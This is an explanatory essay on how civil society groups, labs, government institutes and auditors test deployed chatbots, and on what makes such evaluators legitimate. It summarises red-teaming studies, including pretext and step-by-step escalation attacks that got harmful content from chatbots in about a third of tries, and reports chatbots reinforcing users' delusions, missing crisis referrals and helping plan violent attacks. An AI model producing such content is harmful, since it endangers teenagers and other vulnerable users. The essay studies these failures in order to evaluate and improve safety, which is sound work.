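# Civil society organizations as evaluators of AI: legitimacy, capacity and influence

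## Who tests AI products after release, and how

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products test them before release. After release, consumer groups, university laboratories, government institutes and auditing firms test them again. Each is an evaluator, a person or organization that tests an AI system and reports how it behaves. Many evaluators are civil society organizations, which are nonprofit groups outside government. They might test whether a chatbot gives a teenager advice on self-harm, or whether a safety feature works as advertised.

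### Evaluation, audit and red teaming

An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organization behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly broad definition and reserves "verification" for checking a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used for training.

An audit is narrower than an evaluation. The auditor compares a system or company with a stated standard and gives a verdict, much as an accountant checks a firm's books against accounting rules. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that where no agreed standard exists, readers need to know exactly what the auditor examined and how. Researchers often use the word "audit" more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work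 on auditing whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and more than 66% were concepts or proposals. Many academic "audits" of chatbots are evaluations by the stricter definition, because they report what happened without giving a verdict.

Red teaming is an attempt to make a system fail. The tester may pretend to be writing a novel, or lead a chatbot by small steps from a harmless topic to a dangerous one. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University in Canada had an AI model make 420 such attempts on four chatbots, and 145 of them, about 35%, produced the harmful content in full. That figure reflects what a determined user with some knowledge of the tricks can extract, not how often an ordinary user would encounter the same content.

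Evaluations also differ in who carries them out. In a first-party evaluation, the company's own staff do the testing. In a second-party evaluation, outsiders under contract to the company do it. A third-party evaluator neither built the system nor sells or deploys it. Sources differ on how to classify an auditing firm that the developer pays. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, counts contracted work as second-party, while Brundage and colleagues would call a paid auditor a third party if strict safeguards protect its independence.

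A company's own staff can see material that outsiders cannot, as NTIA notes, but they may also judge its products more leniently. At a workshop summarized in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

### The model and the product

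A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. The chatbot on a phone combines that model with a lot of other software, and evaluators call the combination a deployed system.

Steel and colleagues separate three layers. The first is the model itself, including any cautious behavior it learned in training. The second is the developer system, which the company builds around the model and which other firms' software reaches through an application programming interface (API). This layer usually adds few safeguards. The third is the consumer system, the website or app that the public uses, where the company can add much more. A hidden set of instructions, called the system prompt, steers the model's answers. Automatic filters, called classifiers, screen what the user types and what the model writes. An age check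 may switch off features for children, and memory can carry details from one conversation into the next.

Sometimes a new AI product consists entirely of additions to an existing model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 without a separate teen model, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. (The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families.) The product consists of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. Testing the model alone before release could not have shown whether these additions worked.

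To test how much difference the outer layers make, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to the APIs and chat windows of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other. Across seven systems and nine standard tests, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The researchers tried to make the API behave like the chat window by using publicly circulated system prompts and a range of settings, but could not reliably close the gap. They also could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same version of a model, because companies do not generally disclose this.

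The gap between results from the API and from consumer interfaces can be far wider for behaviour toward vulnerable users, and its direction varies. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a second AI model played a user sliding into delusion or conspiracy theory. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, and it pointed the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the chat window than through the API. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) tested four models for replies that first check whether the user is safe. The models gave no such replies across thirty responses through the API, but each gave some through at least one consumer interface.

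The McGill attacks show why a gap of this kind is hard to interpret. They succeeded against ChatGPT in 62% of runs through the API and 38% through the app. Steel and colleagues could not tell whether added safeguards or a different model explained the drop, because the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API. Meta AI's result was easier to interpret because a filter blocked requests before the model could answer, and only 5% of attacks got through.

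Updates also complicate testing, because a company can change a product overnight without announcing it. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API address twice, two months apart, the behaviour had completely reversed. An average can also hide an update's effects. A policy memo by Steel and colleagues, based on their audit, describes a Gemini update that barely changed the overall failure rate but made some harms easier to elicit and others harder. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the conditions behind them no longer hold. The simpler remedy is to repeat the earlier evaluation and see what has changed.

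### The steps of an outside test

The test of ChatGPT for Teens follows a sequence that most outside tests of a chatbot share.

The evaluator starts by choosing a harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* lists five "Red Lines", harms so severe that one failure may be irreversible: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, access to dangerous substances, disordered eating, and reinforcement of beliefs that reflect an impaired grasp of reality. At this stage, the institute also asks the company for information about the product, and it continues even if the company doesn't reply.

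The institute then writes down what counts as failure, so that nobody decides this after reading the replies. It currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. It sets such thresholds for each test plan using clinical guidance and help from outside experts.

Setting up test accounts is the next task, and it is slow. *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes how staff build accounts set to a specific age and hold the conversations themselves, whereas others script a simulated teenager through an API. The staff concede that a researcher with a test account is still not a teenager who lives with the product. An account's history can also affect the results. When testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, no alert reached the parent.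 Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversation on sensitive topics. The McGill team deliberately used new accounts to isolate the safeguards from the effects of memory, and a test designed that way would have missed this pattern.

When sending prompts, the institute's researchers pose as teenagers who range from curious to provocative. They often repeat a prompt because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. They ran a full set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August, before its teen mode launched. After the launch they ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000, which let them compare the answers from before and after.

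People, another AI model, or both can score a product's replies. In the Princeton study by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants marked every reply for eight behaviours, such as pushing back against the user or reinforcing a delusion, each with a strength from 1 to 3. The two agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours), though the main results held whichever assistant's marks the team used. Steel and colleagues used an AI judge from a company whose products were not under test. A refusal scored 0, a convincing and specific harmful answer scored close to 1, and a score of 0.75 or higher counted as a successful attack.

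The Youth AI Safety Institute uses its results to rate products on a five-level scale. It does not average scores across categories, because good marks for learning could then offset a failure on suicide. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted, and it fell below the 95% threshold on three of the five Red Lines. It consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay. Its overall rating was "Unacceptable Risk", the lowest on the scale.

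Before publishing, the institute shows its findings to the company. It considers factual corrections and notes any change the company makes to the product in the meantime, but the company cannot edit or block the report. Practice elsewhere is less settled. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford HAI workshop that software security has rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, and that AI research has nothing comparable.

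Published findings often lead to disputes about method. ABC News reported in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that OpenAI called the institute's findings inaccurate because most of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active. The institute had confirmed that its accounts were in teen mode, which is a separate setting from parental controls.

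### Four kinds of evaluator

Advocacy and consumer groups choose which products to test, usually to protect a particular public, such as children or shoppers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, worked with the broadcaster CNN to pose as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots. Eight of the ten would help plan violent attacks, Engadget reported in *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Such tests need no one's approval, but a company can close the testers' accounts and a funder can withdraw. The Youth AI Safety Institute's funders include foundations and wealthy individuals, as well as Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. A bad rating has no legal force, so its effect depends on whether parents, schools, journalists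 and legislators act on it.

Academic labs aim to produce knowledge and methods that other researchers can reuse. The Stanford team, for instance, released the software it wrote to question chatbots through their websites. A university can halt a study on ethical or legal grounds. The developer can in effect do the same, because it decides who gets access and on what terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Academic teams usually publish their results in a paper, and some also write for lawmakers. The McGill audit, for example, took its categories of harm from Bill C-34, a Canadian online-safety bill that covers chatbots.

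Government institutes give states their own technical knowledge of AI. An international network that began in November 2024 has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, and now concentrates on the science of measurement (NAAIMES 2026, the network's best-practice document). Some of the institutes' best-known work comes before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in unreleased systems, which the developers then fixed. A government can redirect or close its institute, and a developer that voluntarily shares an unreleased model can stop sharing. Test results inform ministries and developers, and a regulator may draw on them, but they do not in themselves ban a product.

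Commercial auditors sell assurance, a professional opinion that others can rely on. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, from the audit firm BABL AI, describes the roles of the party responsible for the system, the party that commissions the work, and the practitioner who examines the system against criteria. The commissioning party may be a regulator or another outsider, but it may also be the company under examination, which can then limit the scope or end the contract. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims and supply expertise it lacks. A favourable opinion may also help a developer win customers or insurance, and the contract may allow it to keep an unfavourable one private.

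Some organizations fit more than one of these descriptions. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave, are nonprofits and so count as civil society organizations by legal form. Yet they usually have no membership, and their staff and methods resemble those of a research lab. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that third-party evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, which cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal. Such groups sometimes work with non-public information from developers, and a developer that grants this access can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

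| Kind of evaluator | Mandate | Usual access | Usual funder | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy and consumer groups | Self-chosen: protect a particular public | Ordinary user accounts | Foundations and donors, sometimes AI companies | Ratings, reports and public warnings |
| Academic labs | Self-chosen: add to knowledge | User accounts and APIs | Universities and research grants | Papers, data and testing tools |
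| Government institutes | Set by government: inform the state | APIs and, by agreement, unreleased models | Public budgets | Technical reports, guidance and private feedback to developers |
| Commercial auditors | Set by contract: assess against a standard | Company records, staff and systems, within the contract | Usually the company under audit | A verdict or certificate, often with a confidential report |

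## What makes an evaluator legitimate

Legitimacy is an evaluator's entitlement to examine a system and to have others take its findings into account. People easily confuse it with accuracy, credibility, legal authority and influence because a well-run institution tends to have all five. Two hypothetical cases show how they differ.

In the first case, a hobbyist who posts under a pseudonym tests a homework chatbot and correctly reports that it gave dangerous dieting advice in 30 of 200 conversations. In the second, a regulator with a legal mandate to inspect such products publishes a failure rate of 60% for the same chatbot, but its staff tested an outdated version and counted some refusals as failures.

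A finding is accurate if it matches what the product does, so the hobbyist's finding is accurate and the regulator's is not. A finding is credible to the extent that there is good reason to believe it, and an accurate finding can lack credibility. Readers have little reason to believe a stranger's figure with no supporting detail. If the hobbyist also posts the prompts, the full replies and the account settings, other people can repeat the test, and the finding becomes credible even if the hobbyist stays anonymous. The regulator's finding starts out more credible because readers reasonably expect a public body to check its work, but it loses that credibility once somebody looks at the method.

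Legal authority is power under the law, such as the power to demand a company's records, and only the regulator has it. Influence is an effect on what other people do, and it does not always accompany the other qualities. For example, schools might drop the chatbot because of the regulator's mistaken figure while nobody reads the hobbyist's post.

A hobbyist can legitimately use a publicly available product and describe what happened. The company and the public should look at the hobbyist's evidence, but they need not trust the hobbyist further than the evidence warrants. A regulator's mandate entitles its staff to inspect the product and get answers from the company, but it does not oblige anyone to rely on a careless figure. If the staff were habitually careless, the public would have reason to ask whether the regulator should keep its powers.

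In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call a reason to follow a rule "content-independent" if it holds whatever one thinks of the rule itself. For example, a club member who agreed to keep the club's rules has such a reason. The company has one too, because it must answer the regulator's letter before anyone knows whether the concern is sound, whereas the hobbyist can offer only the content of the finding. Most readers of AI evaluations cannot check hundreds of transcripts, so they also rely on who did the test, and the evaluator's legitimacy matters a great deal to them.

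Buchanan and Keohane also distinguish normative legitimacy, where an institution has the right it claims, from sociological legitimacy, where people widely believe it does. An opinion survey cannot show whether an evaluator has that right, but belief still matters in practice because an evaluator whom nobody accepts will change very little.

### Why audiences accept an evaluator

Researchers who study organizations mostly use the sociological sense of legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) sorts legitimacy by why an audience accepts an organization. An organization has pragmatic legitimacy when accepting it serves the audience's interests, and moral legitimacy when the audience approves of what it does. It has cognitive legitimacy when people find it easy to understand, or so familiar that they never think to question it.

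Commercial auditors readily gain pragmatic legitimacy because developers benefit from a favourable opinion. They also gain cognitive legitimacy from their resemblance to accountants, since most people know roughly what an auditor does. Moral legitimacy is harder for them to gain because the client pays for the verdict. Government institutes draw moral legitimacy from the idea of public service. They draw cognitive legitimacy from the public's long familiarity with state inspection, though few voters could say what an AI institute measures. Their pragmatic legitimacy comes from being useful to ministries and to developers who want faults found before release.

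People are used to universities doing research, and scholars' norms of openness win them moral approval. Their pragmatic legitimacy comes mainly from other researchers, who can reuse their methods, while parents get little from a technical paper. An advocacy group that protects children has strong moral support and offers parents something they can use. Its cognitive legitimacy is weaker, because people are less used to a campaign organization sending thousands of prompts to a chatbot than to a consumer group testing car seats.

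*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-authored, revises this framework. Under Suchman's original definition, an organization is legitimate if people perceive its actions as "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of their society. The revision keeps only appropriateness, because including desirability confuses legitimacy with reputation and status. For example, how well known a laboratory is does not determine whether it is legitimate.

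Deephouse and colleagues also describe four states an organization can be in. People take an "accepted" organization for granted, while they have recently examined and approved a "proper" one. A "debated" organization faces active disagreement, and society judges an "illegitimate" one unfit to continue without radical reform. The researchers consider acceptance the most secure state for an organization. It is a risk for an evaluator's audience, however, because a careless evaluator could remain "accepted" for years without anyone checking its work.

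The legitimacy of many evaluators of AI products is still debated. Drawing on earlier work, Deephouse and colleagues distinguish performance challenges, which concern how well an organization does its job, from value challenges, which concern whether it should do that job at all. OpenAI made a performance challenge when it complained about the timing of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens. In that complaint, OpenAI did not dispute the institute's right to test the product.

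All of this can explain why people accept an evaluator but cannot be used to judge whether they should, since they may accept a lenient auditor because leniency suits them.

### Participation, results and procedure

Political scientists have studied when people ought to accept a decision that goes against them. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, identifies two grounds for accepting one in modern democracies. Input legitimacy comes from institutions that respond to what the governed want, or "government by the people". Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve their common problems, or "government for the people". Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output. It depends on whether officials run that process effectively, answer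 for what they do, let outsiders see it, and include and consult the people with a stake.

Schmidt and Scharpf disagree about how far strength on one of these grounds can make up for weakness on another. Schmidt argues that strong participation can offset weak results, and strong results can offset weak participation, but that good procedure cannot make up for weakness in either. Bad procedure, such as corruption, bias or incompetence, discredits both. Scharpf is stricter and denies that strength on one ground can fully replace another.

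Evaluators do not make policy, so the terms have to be adapted. Input means that the people a product affects help decide which harms to test for and what counts as failure. Output means the real faults the evaluator finds and, ideally, a safer product. Throughput means how the evaluator plans, runs, scores and reports the test.

An advocacy group with voting members can claim some input from them, but many groups have no such members, and speaking for the public raises further difficulties. Its results can be valuable when it tests products that others have overlooked. The Youth AI Safety Institute gains procedural legitimacy from its preset thresholds and its control over its own reports. Academic labs rarely consult the people a product affects. The McGill audit is a partial exception, because its list of harms came from lawmakers rather than from the researchers' own interests. A lab's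 main strength is that it publishes its methods, but its results often reach other researchers long before they reach users.

Voters have input into government institutes through ministers and officials. Buchanan and Keohane warn that such a chain can grow so long that the popular will has only a nominal effect. The institutes have produced good results, but much of their feedback is private and outsiders can't judge how they reached it. Commercial auditors have the least public input, because the client and the contract set the scope of their work. They may follow demanding professional procedures and find serious faults, but when their reports are confidential, almost nobody can confirm that they did.

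Schmidt's point about procedure applies only partly to evaluators. Careful work cannot make up for testing a harm that nobody suffers. But procedure matters more in testing than in government, because readers are less able to judge the result for themselves. A pensioner can tell whether a pension reform worked without knowing how the committee reached it, while a parent who reads that a chatbot mishandles crisis conversations has to rely mainly on the method to decide whether to believe it. The procedure also has to be presented in a form people can use. Schmidt notes that the EU published so much about its own workings that they became harder to follow, and an evaluator who posts 4,000 raw transcripts without a guide would repeat the mistake.

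### Standards for institutions that nobody elected

AI evaluators are unelected, like the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard of legitimacy for global bodies like those two. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted it to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, so he did not regard it as tied to one type of institution.

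They begin by rejecting two simpler tests. Under the legal test, a global institution is legitimate if states created it by consent under international law. They object that a tyranny has no legitimacy to pass on, and that a weak state can hardly refuse to join a body that controls world trade. The democratic test would give everyone in the world an equal say, which no existing political structure could deliver. The legal test also fails for the careless regulator, because a mandate shows where the regulator's power came from but not how well it uses it.

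In place of these tests they propose three criteria, and an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more fully it meets them. *Minimal moral acceptability* means that it does not persist in serious injustice. *Comparative benefit* means that it provides something valuable that people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible alternative would do much better. *Institutional integrity* means that its conduct matches its professed goals and procedures. As an example of failed integrity they cite the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government and its associates.

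All four kinds of evaluator can meet the moral minimum if they avoid harms such as exposing real teenagers to danger during a test or publishing private conversations. Their comparative benefits differ. Government institutes can examine unreleased models, auditors can read company records, academics develop methods, and advocacy groups look at products as families use them. An evaluator that only repeats the work of a better-equipped one has a weaker claim to legitimacy, although an independent repeat is a benefit when nobody has confirmed the original result.

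Evaluators typically fail to act with integrity in a few ways. A consumer group might promise equal treatment but go easy on its funders, or a laboratory might advertise open data but withhold the awkward parts. An institute might drop a finding that embarrassed a minister. An auditor might call itself independent while its client decides what it may see.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane also require it to enable outsiders to examine it and to contest the standards by which it judges its own success. Outsiders can more easily see that an institution refuses to answer questions than find out what it is hiding. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to a used-car buyer, who is right to assume the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car.

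Academic labs usually meet this requirement, and advocacy groups can if they publish their prompts and scoring rules. Government institutes and commercial auditors find it harder because they often hold company secrets. Legitimacy also depends on whom an evaluator answers to. In Buchanan and Keohane's example, the World Bank was highly accountable to its largest donors but much less so to the people its rules affected. An auditor who answers only to the developer is in a similar position.

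Anonymity reduces the hobbyist's legitimacy. Other people can rerun the 200 conversations, but they cannot find out whether the hobbyist works for a rival company, or tested five chatbots and published only the worst result.

### The argument for uninvited evaluation

Buchanan and Keohane give outsiders a central place in their theory. They call them "external epistemic actors", meaning people and groups who gather and interpret information about an institution in order to influence it. Advocacy organizations are a leading example, and nobody has to invite them. A similar case for uninvited tests of AI products has four premises:

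1. People whom an AI system affects have a claim to an independent check on it.
2. Developers and governments do not fully provide that check.
3. A body with sound, open methods and no disqualifying interest may provide it unasked.
4. Some civil society organizations are such bodies.

If all four hold, some civil society organizations may test deployed systems and publish what they find without anyone's permission.

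A sceptic can object to premise 1 that having an interest in something does not in itself give people a claim to it. People have an interest in good restaurants, for example, but nobody owes them an independent inspection of the menu. On the account of rights that Buchanan and Keohane adopt from the philosopher Joseph Raz, an interest grounds a right when it is important enough to place duties on other people. Physical safety clearly qualifies. The sceptic can add that dissatisfied users are free to leave, but this is a poor safeguard for someone who does not know about a fault or whose school chose the product. These replies support checks for self-harm advice or dangerous instructions much better than checks for dull prose.

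Premise 2 is a factual claim, and the facts may change. Developers test their products with access that no outsider can match, and government institutes have caught problems before release. A defender of the premise can point out that companies judge their own work, and that a test before release cannot cover features added later, such as ChatGPT's teen mode, in which the Youth AI Safety Institute found serious failures.

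If a government began testing every widely used chatbot and publishing the results, though, there would be less need for uninvited tests. Buchanan and Keohane give a reason to keep them anyway. When many outsiders hold different pieces of information, insiders cannot predict which pieces someone will put together, so they have an incentive to behave well throughout. A single official tester, however competent, would be easier to predict.

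The objection to premise 3 is that good methods do not give someone the authority to inspect a company, just as skill does not entitle an accountant to examine a stranger's accounts. The public also cannot vote out a self-appointed tester who makes damaging mistakes. But testing a public product is closer to reviewing a book than to auditing private accounts, because the tester uses only what the company offers to everyone. Terms of service may still forbid the test, which creates legal risk but does not show that the test is wrong. The premise requires open methods because testers can make mistakes, and a company that can see the prompts and scoring can show where the tester went wrong. Some details should still stay private, such as a working technique for extracting weapons instructions.

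Under Premise 3, an organization may evaluate AI but has no duty to do so. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for the mistake of assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the means and nobody else is acting. A charity doesn't owe the public a test of every chatbot just because it can test chatbots. Developers and governments also can't treat the charity's work as fulfilling their own duties.

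Critics of premise 4 say that advocacy groups have a disqualifying interest of their own. Alarming results bring headlines and donations, so a campaigner's wish to find harm may be as strong as a developer's wish not to. This is a serious worry about particular groups, but as a general objection it would also disqualify academics, who want publishable results, and auditors, who want to keep their clients. Buchanan and Keohane ask only that outsiders' interests not coincide too closely with those of the institution they check. For a tester, it is more useful to ask how much the method lets the interest shape the result. Setting failure thresholds in advance and using identical prompts before and after a product change both reduce that influence. Money from developers can also give a group a reason not to find harm, and the Youth AI Safety Institute receives some. The word "some" in premise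 4 is therefore essential, because a group qualifies through its conduct rather than its nonprofit status.

### More power needs more legitimacy

The argument supports a right to test, publish and expect a serious reply, but not a right to be obeyed. A stronger right would need a stronger justification. Scharpf explains that legitimacy gives people a reason to accept decisions that go against them, so the need for it rises with the importance of the interests a decision may violate. A policy that affects life, liberty or property therefore needs far more justification than one that leaves everyone better off.

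Evaluators can use very different amounts of power, and the same reasoning suggests what each use requires.

| What the evaluator does | What others may lose | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a finding | The developer's reputation, if readers believe it | Honest methods that others can check, and prompt correction of errors |
| Issues a rating or warning | Sales, and the trust of readers who act on the rating without checking | The above, plus stated criteria, equal treatment of products, disclosure of interests and a chance for the company to reply |
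| Certifies a product | Market access for products without a certificate, and safety for buyers if the certificate is wrong | The above, plus an agreed standard, independence from the client and a way to appeal |
| Blocks a release | The developer's freedom to sell and the public's use of the product | The above, plus a legal mandate, published reasons, review by a court and control by elected officials |

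A hobbyist meets the requirements for publishing a finding if the evidence is open. A careless regulator meets the legal requirement for blocking a release but fails the much earlier requirement of competence. The same error also does more damage when the regulator makes it, because a company can rebut a mistaken post in an afternoon, while a mistaken order may keep a useful product off the market for months.

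An evaluator can have more power over others than its formal role suggests. A nonprofit's rating has no legal force, but if every school district in a country refused to buy products with a low rating, the nonprofit would in effect control a market. It would then need the same safeguards as a certifier, whatever its founding documents say. An evaluator can gain this power without seeking it, when a legislature or a large buyer writes its rating into a rule.

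Buchanan and Keohane would avoid the problem by having many civil society groups do the monitoring while legislatures handle sanctions. Scharpf observes that independent agencies in democracies make binding choices under laws that set their purposes, and that a majority can reverse those choices or revoke the agencies' independence. Advocacy groups are under no comparable control, which is a good reason not to let them make binding decisions.

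### Critics with an official role

Governments have begun to give civil society groups formal roles in overseeing technology companies. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that has applied in full since February 2024, lets national regulators name "trusted flaggers". These organizations look for potentially illegal content and report it to the platforms. To qualify, they must show expertise and independence.

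Siapera and Farries (2025), in *Platform governance and civil society organisations*, argue that taking part in platform governance can lead critics to help sustain the system they were meant to check. In their account, which draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, a state that prefers companies to regulate themselves leaves outside groups to protect users' rights, often without the money or powers to do so. To get a hearing, the groups must express their concerns in terms that officials and companies can act on. They end up negotiating over transparency reports or content rules but not the platforms' business model, and their presence makes the system look more democratic than it is.

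The evidence comes from interviews with senior staff at five leading European digital rights organizations in March and April 2024, the groups' websites, and one author's experience as a director of such an organization. One interviewee said the law's auditing provisions appealed to campaigners partly because they guaranteed them work, "a piece of the pie". Another had tried to raise race, gender and redress for users, and found officials more interested in audits. Two said platforms had presented civil society's arguments as agreement with the platforms' own position.

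None of the five organizations took money directly from platforms, although one had not ruled it out. Siapera and Farries describe less direct forms of influence, such as invitations to private meetings, ready-made research and help with publicity. They also found no national rules that state how a group's donors or ties to platforms affect its selection as a trusted flagger.

Five interviews can show how this might happen, but they are too few to show how often. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks, and the law had been in full force for only a few weeks. The theory is also hard to test, because under it even groups that oppose the system may prop it up. Better evidence would come from following groups before and after they accept an official role, to see whether they drop earlier criticisms.

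Even so, the mechanism is plausible for AI evaluators. A nonprofit that helps a developer write its test plan has a stake in the plan's success, and may hesitate to call it inadequate later. Siapera and Farries advise groups to set their own terms for dealing with companies and to keep to them in public. An evaluator's terms could include the right to publish criticism of both the testing programme and the products it covers.

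## Speaking for the people an AI system affects

Evaluators often say they have tested a product on behalf of children, patients, tenants or consumers in general. This is a representative claim, a claim to speak or act for a group of people whether or not they chose the speaker, and usually they did not. In 2000, after protesters had shut down trade talks in Seattle, *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?", because governments were taking the anti-poverty charity's advice on debt relief. The magazine considered the answer, nobody, decisive. Many political theorists disagree, and their reasons help to show what an AI evaluator needs before it can make such a claim.

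### Representation without an election

To represent people is to "make present again" those who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* takes this definition from Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* separates standing for people from acting for them. Someone can stand for others just by resembling them or serving as their symbol. Someone who acts for others may have been authorized by them beforehand or may have to answer to them afterwards, but Pitkin gives most weight to whether the representative's actions serve their interests and respond to them. An adult who tests a chatbot through a teenager's account may act for teenagers without resembling them.

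People's wishes can differ from their interests. In one of Pitkin's examples, you attend a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones would panic and choose badly, but your job can't be to do the same. It must be to do either what Jones would want or what is best for Jones.

*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* argues that Pitkin's phrase "standing for" is a poor label because it leaves out that a picture shows its subject *as* something, the way a cartoon might show a minister as a fox. Evaluators also portray people as something whenever they script a test user. A script in which a 14-year-old describes her despair in full sentences portrays teenagers as people who announce a crisis clearly. If real teenagers joke about it or hint at it, the test measures how the product treats a rare kind of teenager.

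Saward (2006) argues in *The Representative Claim* that portraying the people represented is the core of all political representation. Saward criticizes Pitkin for treating their interests as known facts, when representatives construct a version of them. In Saward's theory, a representative claim has five parts: a maker presents a subject as standing for an object, which is related to a referent, and offers the claim to an audience. Suppose a child-safety group tells a parliamentary committee that chatbots endanger teenagers. The group is both the maker and the subject, since it presents itself as the teenagers' defender. The object is a picture of teenagers as impressionable and in need of protection. The referent is the actual teenagers, who have many other traits as well, and the audience is the committee.

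People can reject the way a representative portrays them. At the 2005 British election the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, and Saward notes that the vote did not bear this out. Saward calls such a rejection "reading back", and imagines a constituent who asks, "who are you to tell me what I want?" A claim to represent people can also silence them, because an audience that has heard from their supposed representative may see no need to hear from them. But the claim also draws attention to them and gives them something to dispute.

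Voters hear what politicians say about them, but the audience for an AI evaluation is more often parents, journalists and legislators. The teenagers in the example may never learn that anyone has described them, so they have little chance to accept or dispute the description.

Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* distinguishes two constituencies for judging a self-appointed representative's claim to speak for others. The claimed constituency is the group the representative says it speaks for, and the authorizing constituency is the group that can approve its conduct and hold it to account. The musician Bono claims to speak for Africans who suffer from poverty and disease, but seeks authorization from ONE, a campaign organization with more than seven million members. If few of those members are the Africans he claims to speak for, the arrangement may be paternalistic. Montanaro does not think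 this is enough to condemn it. Bono may have helped persuade rich countries to double their funding, which is a real good, but he did not do so in a recognizably democratic way.

Montanaro's thesis, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, states the democratic ideal behind speaking for affected people, which is that people should have some say in collective decisions that may affect them. Elections often fall short of this ideal because a vote conveys little about what the voter wants on a particular issue, and because electoral districts leave out people who live elsewhere but bear the consequences. Self-appointed groups can speak for some of the people left out.

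### Judging an evaluator by its use of power

Many organizations avoid the question by denying that they represent anyone. A survey cited in Rubenstein's *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014) found that fewer than 10% of the international charities examined claimed to speak for people or organizations in poorer countries. Rubenstein thinks the denials are only partly true, but arguing about them doesn't settle the matter because theorists have no agreed way to tell when representation occurs. If it depends on what the organization says about itself, any group can avoid the obligations of a representative by denying that it is one. If it depends on what the audience believes, the organization has no say in the standard it must meet. And if making claims about other people's interests is enough, the same activity can usually also be described as research or public debate.

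Rubenstein would ask instead whether a group misuses its power to shape the policies of governments and other coercive institutions. The main example is Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial law. It required companies to show that minerals in their products had not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo, or had not contributed to the conflict there. Two Western advocacy organizations, Enough and Global Witness, helped write it. Congolese and American critics warned that mining companies would leave and put tens of thousands of miners out of work. Rubenstein concludes that this largely happened, though Enough disagrees.

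On Rubenstein's account, the two organizations misused their power even if they only offered an expert opinion on American legislation, because they helped to displace Congolese groups that knew more and might have represented the miners better. Displacement is one of four misuses of power that Rubenstein describes. The most serious is damaging the basic interests of poor or marginalized people. Another is gaining the power to interfere in others' lives without any pressure to consider what those people want, even if the group never uses that power. The last is the "lowball" offer, a deal that helps a weaker partner who accepts it only because past or present injustice has left them with nothing better.

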